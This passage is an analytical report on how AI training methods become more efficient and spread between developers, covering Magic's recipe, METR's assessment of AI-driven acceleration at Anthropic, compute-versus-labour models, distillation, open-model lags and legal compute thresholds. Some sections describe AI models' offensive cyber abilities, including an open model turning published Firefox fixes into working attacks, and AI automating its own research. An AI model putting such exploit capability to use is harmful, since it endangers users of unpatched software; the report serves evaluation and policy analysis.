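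Magic credits "tens of changes" to the network, the update rule, the training objective and the data. The gains from these changes multiplied. They combined better than the MIT group's improvements did, perhaps because Magic kept testing new changes on top of the ones it had already adopted. Efficiency improved about 500-fold relative to a model from late 2024, mostly after early 2026. It rose 1.9-fold by early 2026, a further 11-fold by July and a further 24-fold by September.

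Finding this recipe took much more compute than the final run. Magic lists the operations for its large runs since late 2024, including those for early versions it has since replaced. They total about 8.3 × 10^24, nearly as much as DeepSeek used for the final run of V4 Pro, and this excludes smaller experiments. A company that already knew the recipe could repeat the result for half a million dollars, but finding it probably cost tens of millions.

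### Do small teams discover and large ones validate?

Muon's history suggests that small groups with few chips come up with ideas, and companies with many chips find out which ones work. AdamW and byte-pair encoding also fit this pattern, since universities introduced them and companies adopted them.

Magic's experience shows why the second half of the work needs so much compute. The company found speedruns useful for quick feedback, but "many things that improve tiny models don't improve big models". It also found that deleting some features that most language models have did no harm at scale. Magic therefore tests each change by training three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change only if a curve fitted to the results predicts a gain at full size. Every few weeks it tries the accumulated changes at a tenth of full scale, and every few months it does a full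 run.

A contest with a fixed model size can't show how an idea's savings change with scale. An idea that saves nothing at 124 million parameters loses, even if it would save half the compute in a frontier run. Since the largest past gains depended on scale, a small contest looks like a poor place to find the next one. The transformer is a partial counterexample, because its advantage over the LSTM was already large in the MIT group's short runs, so a small group could have noticed it.

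Other discoveries take a lot of compute to make as well as to test. DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to establish the Chinchilla rule, and reasoning models depended on a strong pretrained model. A university group with 10^22 operations would have struggled to make either discovery.

Companies need not be at the frontier to validate new methods, however. Moonshot's largest test of Muon took about a seventh of the compute of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Magic's largest run on its current recipe took about a twelfth. A company with 10^24 operations to spare can therefore both find methods and confirm them at a commercially relevant scale. University groups can mostly only find them, so their best route to influence is to publish and hope that a company adopts their ideas. The main division is therefore between researchers who can run 10^24 operations and those who can't, rather than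 between frontier developers and everyone else.

### AI systems that do the research

AI systems could change this division, because they supply researchers' labour to anyone who can pay for the computing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives several measurements of how far this has gone. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

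Three of Anthropic's tests come closer to the search for efficient methods. In the first, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Like the NanoGPT speedrun, this test has a fixed goal and a quick score, and AI has become much better at it than people.

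The second test involved an open research question, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a problem it shares with the contest entries that help only tiny models.

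The third test measured judgement. Anthropic took 129 real research sessions in which a person had followed an unproductive lead, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the person 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. The increase shows that Claude is improving at choosing what to try, but not that it has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the researchers selected moments when the person had gone wrong.

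### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These measurements concern individual tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated whether Anthropic as a whole was developing better models faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

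The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

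This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A third possibility is the late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

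METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is more confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods supplied a little over half of the progress of leading models up to 2025. If the same was true of Anthropic, and the contribution of compute has stayed the same, Anthropic's total pace could double only if the contribution of better methods nearly tripled.

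Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's researchers write that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table describing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR's full case may be stronger than the public version, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. The researchers saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

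Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed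 the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Compute or labour?

If AI supplies most of the labour in research, experiment compute may become the scarce input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for this reason. Researchers whose output rises thanks to AI need more compute to test their ideas, so a company has a strong incentive to buy it. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

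progress = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of a company's researchers. With research compute unchanged, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. AI labour accounts for 0.46 of that increase of 1.0, or slightly less than half, and the added compute accounts for the rest. Tadepalli also estimates AI's share at below 50 per cent.

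The same formula helps reconcile Anthropic's figures with METR's. If staff produce four times as much with AI, progress at constant compute speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1, which is close to METR's estimate. But the estimate of staff output is disputed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the eightfold rise in code that researchers' effective output had at least doubled, assuming the code is as good as before, but others at METR disagree.

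An estimate of how much faster Anthropic is because AI exists should include the added compute, since the company would otherwise have had less reason to buy it. But to estimate what a limit on research compute would achieve, the added compute should be counted separately, and Tadepalli concludes that the result favours such limits.

A stronger version of the argument leaves labour out altogether. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that only experiment compute limits the discovery of better methods. Their model has two equations:

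Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve. That speed rises with experiment compute, E, and λ sets how strongly. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

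Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That growth can stay constant only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ. In the long run, then:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved about 3.5-fold a year. If experiment compute grew fourfold a year, an assumption for this example, λ/β is about 0.9. If the growth rate of experiment compute then halved, so that it only doubled each year, efficiency gains would eventually slow to about 1.9-fold a year. If training compute slowed in the same way, the time horizon would grow at half its earlier rate. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that AI capable of month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

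They tested only one part of the model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and compute varies, time horizons rose with compute in roughly the way the model requires. This supports the link between compute and capability, but it does not test whether experiment compute determines how quickly researchers find new methods. They also acknowledge that other models would fit the same data.

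Developments since then count against the compute-only version. The model assumes that time horizons keep doubling every seven months, but Anthropic reports that they now double about every four months. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI labour, which the model excludes by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues said their forecast would hold only until AI could speed up its own development without more compute, a possibility known as a software-only singularity.

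An appendix to their paper adds labour to the second equation, combined with compute in the same way as in Greenblatt's formula. The growth rate of efficiency depends on a weighted average of the growth in compute and the growth in labour. If a government froze experiment compute while AI tripled effective labour every year, methods would improve about 1.7-fold a year for as long as labour kept growing at that rate, assuming that labour has a weight of 0.55 and λ/β is still 0.9. In the compute-only model, the rate of improvement would fall towards zero. How much limiting chips would slow research therefore depends heavily on the weight on labour, which nobody has measured well. The formula may also overstate what labour can do, because it assumes that more thinking can always replace some experiments. If some questions can only be settled by a large training run, extra AI researchers would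 have to wait for the results.

### Does automated research help the leaders or the followers?

The compute-only model implies that a developer working alone with a tenth of a rival's experiment compute would have methods about one-eighth as efficient (a factor of 10^0.9). Magic's result contradicts this, at least compared with DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. But developers do not work in isolation, and Magic could read what others had published. The model also leaves out good judgement about what to try and a narrower choice of goals. Experiment compute probably determines how fast a developer progresses over several years, but not which developer makes a particular discovery.

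AI labour adds to the leaders' advantage because they can use their strongest models before anyone else, sometimes without ever releasing them, and can run far more copies. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use about 10,000 times more compute on their own AI systems than outsiders do. In Greenblatt's formula, if everyone's labour rises fourfold, everyone speeds up 2.1-fold and the leaders keep the same proportional advantage. If the leader's internal model raises its labour eightfold while the public model raises its rivals' labour fourfold, the leader's proportional advantage grows by a factor of 1.46. Epoch AI expects an effect of this kind to widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

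Followers also gain, because a small company that could not hire researchers at $350,000 a year can rent AI labour by the hour. The supervision experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, which a university department could afford. Access to strong public models removes much of the leaders' advantage in recruitment. The tasks that AI does best, such as speeding up a small training program, also need very few chips.

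On the present evidence, automated research probably favours developers with a lot of experiment compute. It makes ideas and small experiments easier for everyone to produce, but tests at scale still take a lot of compute. Claude's supervision method failed to transfer to larger models. This is a single case, but Magic and Moonshot had the same difficulty with methods that people had found. AI could shift the advantage back towards developers with less compute if it became good at predicting from small runs what would work in large ones. Magic already does this with three small models and a fitted curve, and better predictions would reduce the number of large runs that a follower needs.

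Who can find the next large gain depends a lot on whether the leading developers keep selling access to their best models. If a developer reserves its strongest system for its own research, rivals can't use that system to do research work or get answers from it. The larger the gap between internal and public models, the less of the benefit from automated research reaches anyone else.

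## How quickly do efficiency gains spread, and by what routes?

A developer's progress can reach its rivals when it sells access to a strong model. Rivals also read its papers, download the models it publishes, hire its staff, work out its methods from hints and occasionally steal them. Some of these routes give rivals the training method, while others give them only the ability it produced. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues described depends on progress spreading by these routes.

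### Published papers

A paper gives readers the idea and usually the main settings. It does not prove that the idea works at scale, and checking that takes time. Muon, for example, reached Moonshot's large-scale test two months after publication and Kimi K2 after seven months.

Adoption also depends on when a developer next starts a training run and how much risk it will accept. The paper on rotary position embedding appeared in April 2021. EleutherAI used the method in a 6-billion-parameter model within two months, but Meta's LLaMA 1, which also used it, did not appear until February 2023.

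Epoch AI points out that the largest companies still follow the academic literature, so a published method usually helps both them and the companies behind them, and does little to narrow the gap.

### Open-weight models with technical reports

An open-weight release gives outsiders more than a paper does. They get the exact network design and the trained parameters, and often a technical report on how the developer trained the model. Anyone with enough chips to run the model can use its full capability from the day of release, without paying for pretraining.

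Open releases usually leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Better data saved more compute than better model recipes in Patel and Han's small runs, and data choices probably explain much of Magic's saving. A developer training its own model from scratch can therefore copy the network design but has to rediscover much of what made the training efficient.

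Developers can also stop publishing. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Epoch AI was reporting that Meta would keep its next generation closed, at least at first. However, DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 encouraged other Chinese companies, including the previously closed Baidu, to open their models.

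### Working out a method from hints

Rivals can often reconstruct an unpublished method once they know that it works and roughly what it involves. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put more effort into it.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein program, is a well-documented case. DeepMind demonstrated it at an international contest at the end of November 2020 and published the full method on 15 July 2021. In between, a small academic team built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention, that it started from groups of related protein sequences, and that a single network predicted the three-dimensional structure from those sequences, but it did not know the detailed design, the loss functions or the training techniques.

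The team finished within about seven months, and its paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10^21, but it suspects that AlphaFold 2 was still the more efficient system, given its higher accuracy. The hints were enough for the team to reproduce most of the capability, and the unpublished details probably account for much of the remaining ten points.

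### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and that scores rose with both more of this training and more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model, and it hid the full chain of reasoning from users.

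DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's o1 preview. It released V3, an ordinary language model, on 26 December. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, along with R1's weights and a description of the method.

The core of the method is short. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and coding problems that a program can check, and had it attempt each one several times. The training procedure then compares each attempt with the average for that problem:

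advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek had published this algorithm in early 2024, before o1, so it already had a suitable tool when o1 showed that applying one to long chains of reasoning was worth the compute.

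Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10^25. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. If both figures are right, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's new kind of model with a tenth of the compute.

Most of that saving came from the methods DeepSeek had used to make its base model, V3, efficient, such as mixture of experts, rather than from the reasoning method. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula 6 × N × D gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its pretraining alone. The comparison is therefore mainly between two base models. The idea of the reasoning model spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek in a few months, but DeepSeek's efficient pretraining was largely its own work. Epoch AI cautions that many claims about how cheap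 R1 was are exaggerated.

The 130 days may misstate how long the method took to spread. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its real lead longer. But Epoch AI cites word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If so, Anthropic had the method five months before it released its first reasoning model in February 2025. Release dates depend on product schedules and training runs as well as on knowledge. Even a follower that understands the leader's method at once may need time for a new training run, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long that might take.

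### Staff who change employer

Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed, which settings matter and how large a gain was at full scale. Jianlin Su, who led the work on rotary position embedding at Zhuiyi Technology, later worked on scaling up Muon at Moonshot. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, researchers can start at a rival almost immediately because the state does not enforce most non-compete agreements, though trade-secret law still forbids taking confidential material.

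Researchers move both to and from the leading developers. Epoch AI mentions some who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a smaller French developer, but also the many who leave universities for companies with far more compute. The leaders pay more, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The net movement probably favours the leaders.

Nobody has measured how much efficiency passes between AI developers in this way. The closest evidence Epoch AI cites is an estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10 per cent. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. However, market value is a poor proxy for training efficiency, so the estimate supports little more than the view that firms benefit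 from their rivals' research.

### Theft of methods

A thief who copies a developer's training code and experiment logs gets the most complete version of a method, including the details that hints and interviews leave out. These files can also be far smaller than a model's weights, and so easier to smuggle out.

In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing, while he was involved with Chinese companies, confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case concerned infrastructure more than training methods. It can't be used to estimate how often training methods are stolen or how long a thief takes to use them, since victims may never notice a theft and have reasons to keep quiet about it.

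### How distillation works

Distillation transfers ability without necessarily transferring the method that produced it. In the strict sense, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary text shows only which token came next. A teacher might instead give "mat" a probability of 0.6, "floor" 0.3 and "sofa" 0.1. The student trains to minimise

loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Each position in the text then carries much more information than a single correct answer would.

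Outsiders rarely have access to a closed model's full probabilities, so they use a looser version that needs only its answers:

1. The developer collects questions in the areas where it wants the student to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, including the reasoning if the teacher displays it.
3. It removes wrong or poor answers, for example by checking solutions to mathematics problems.
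4. It trains an existing model to predict the stored answers token by token, as in pretraining.

The developer saves compute because the teacher has already found the successful lines of reasoning, and the student only has to imitate them. In the o1 method, a model has to find them itself by trial and error, generating many attempts and discarding most.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI classes this as distillation from probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes training the Qwen models on R1's written answers, a method outsiders can also use. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one pass through the examples takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 8 × 10^20 operations. That is about a five-thousandth of the estimate for R1, though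 it excludes Qwen2.5's pretraining, which Alibaba had already done.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

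AIME is a difficult American school mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The 7-billion-parameter student scores only 4.5 points below its teacher on MATH, but more than 20 points below it on each of the other two tests. The smallest student scores 84 per cent on MATH, but on GPQA it scores less than nine points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Distillation can therefore put a narrow skill into a very small model, but broad knowledge and harder reasoning need more parameters.

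The compute saved by distillation varies just as much between tests. Epoch AI finds that distillation from R1 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by orders of magnitude. The evidence for savings on broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model whose training pipeline included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the causes. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human judges preferred the larger model only about 56 per cent of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on other tests, especially of factual recall.

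From these cases, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher it cites, argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the developer's own systems. A distiller can start work as soon as the teacher model goes on sale, but cannot get ahead of the teacher's developer through distillation.

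### The accusations over Claude

In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs. It alleged that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Lambert assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would make 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

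The accusation rests on usage records held by Anthropic, which competes with all three companies. Epoch AI's account includes no reply from any of them. Some evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic comes from comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek. Shared phrasing is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since text from popular chatbots is now common on the web and any developer may collect it by accident.

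### How far behind the followers are

Researchers measure the lag of open-weight models by taking the best open-weight score on some scale and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

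The lag on any given date includes the time since the last open release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and R1 was 130 days behind, exactly the time between the o1 preview and R1's release.

Epoch AI smooths out these jumps by averaging the gap over time on its own Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI calculation gave three months and 7 points, but the two estimates are too close to show that the gap is widening.

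Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Since log₂(1.74) is 0.8, the lag is 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. Mozilla also finds that task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about eleven months if both rates held. But Anthropic reports that task length now doubles about every four months, and if closed models improve at that rate, open models would hardly gain on them.

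Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against measuring the gap over several years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed. They note that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

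Government evaluators have focused on cyberattack ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats open models' lag behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. It tested models on separate cyber tasks and on simulated company networks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found open models four to seven months behind, down from an earlier lag of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to cyber tests.

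| Source | Scale | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| The Decoder, on AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber version of the Capabilities Index | 6 to 7 months |

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also approximate the lag of Chinese developers, although companies such as Alibaba keep their best models closed. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cybersecurity, software engineering, science and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones.

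In July 2026 Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought it was probably the strongest Chinese model and the best open-weight one (*The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its cyber abilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The leading American models achieved full exploits, which let an attacker run any program on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none.

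The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible cause. A student model learns only from what its teacher will write, and American developers train their models to refuse many requests for exploits. If that is the explanation, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of the abilities they restrict, though they would not prevent it for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

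### Why the scale matters

Whether followers seem to be catching up can depend on the scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer that invests exponentially more in training each year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and methods, which multiply the effective compute of the fixed-budget developer by a each year and that of the frontier developer by a larger factor, b. For a performance measure P and starting compute C₀, they ask whether the gap eventually vanishes:

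P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

The gap provably vanishes if P has an upper limit. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, for example, the fixed-budget developer must eventually catch up. If P has no upper limit, the gap vanishes only when P grows more slowly than log(log(C)), given mild conditions on the shape of P.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader fails 10 per cent of tasks and a follower 20 per cent, and that some years later they fail 1 per cent and 4 per cent. The gap in their scores has shrunk from ten points to three, but the follower now fails four times as often as the leader, up from twice as often. A user who can check and correct every answer may no longer notice the difference, but for someone who wants a system to run unattended for a long time, the leader's advantage has grown.

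Measuring the gap in months avoids part of this problem, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the date on which a closed model first reached a given score. This measure is still unreliable for tests that the models have nearly saturated, where a tiny difference in score can correspond to many months.

### A lag in capability and a lag in method

All of the measured lags are in capability. The lag in method, meaning the time a follower takes to train as efficiently as the leader once did, can be very different, because capability also depends on compute and on access to a teacher model.

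As a rough illustration, assume that leading developers' training compute grows fourfold a year and their methods improve sixfold, in line with the estimates quoted earlier. Their effective compute then grows 24-fold a year, or about 2.9-fold in four months. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be almost nine months behind. If it is only four months behind, it is getting about 3.5 times as much out of each operation as the leader. Better methods may explain this, but Epoch AI guesses that distillation alone could supply a factor of this size, and tuning the model to the benchmarks could too. The follower's own methods could therefore be no better than the leader's, or worse.

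Magic's pretraining methods were well ahead of DeepSeek's, reaching the same loss with a fiftieth of the compute.

A follower that has learned a leader's methods can keep using them whatever the leader does. But a follower that relies on distillation needs a continuing supply of strong models to imitate, so its capability lag would grow if the leader restricted sales.

### Gains that stay secret

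Frontier developers publish much less about their methods than they did when the transformer and GPT-2 came out. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the design, the data and the training compute. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 do not reveal the companies' methods either.

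Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are more direct evidence, because the company justified them by saying the information could speed up other developers. METR says it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Anthropic therefore believes it knows useful things that its rivals don't. That belief could be mistaken or self-serving. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that the assessment came out shortly before the company's stock market debut, when it had every reason to protect its trade secrets. But the company's explanation also fits chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, since spreading such information would speed it up.

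These secrets could still be large despite the short capability lags. A follower can match a model's scores by distillation without learning how its developer trained it, and the statistical work by Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences in efficiency between companies. The lags also leave out models that developers never release. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If a developer uses a new method only in private models, outsiders cannot see those models' scores or outputs, and rivals can learn about the method only from people who have worked there or by theft.

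## What happens to a legal compute threshold when training becomes cheaper?

Lawmakers set a compute threshold as a fixed number of operations, but the models above and below it change every year. Better methods let developers train capable models with less compute than the threshold, while growing budgets push ordinary commercial models over it. These two trends have led to contradictory advice. Some researchers want the European Union to raise its threshold from 10^25 operations to 10^26, while Anthropic wants large American developers to face a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26.

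### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Compute test | Company test | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | Decision of the European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | New legislation, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Number is part of the statute |

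Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is treated as having systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents, as Ansari explains. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this class, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. It can also amend the threshold, and the Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

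California has no such fallback for models below its threshold. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a short transparency report when releasing it and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

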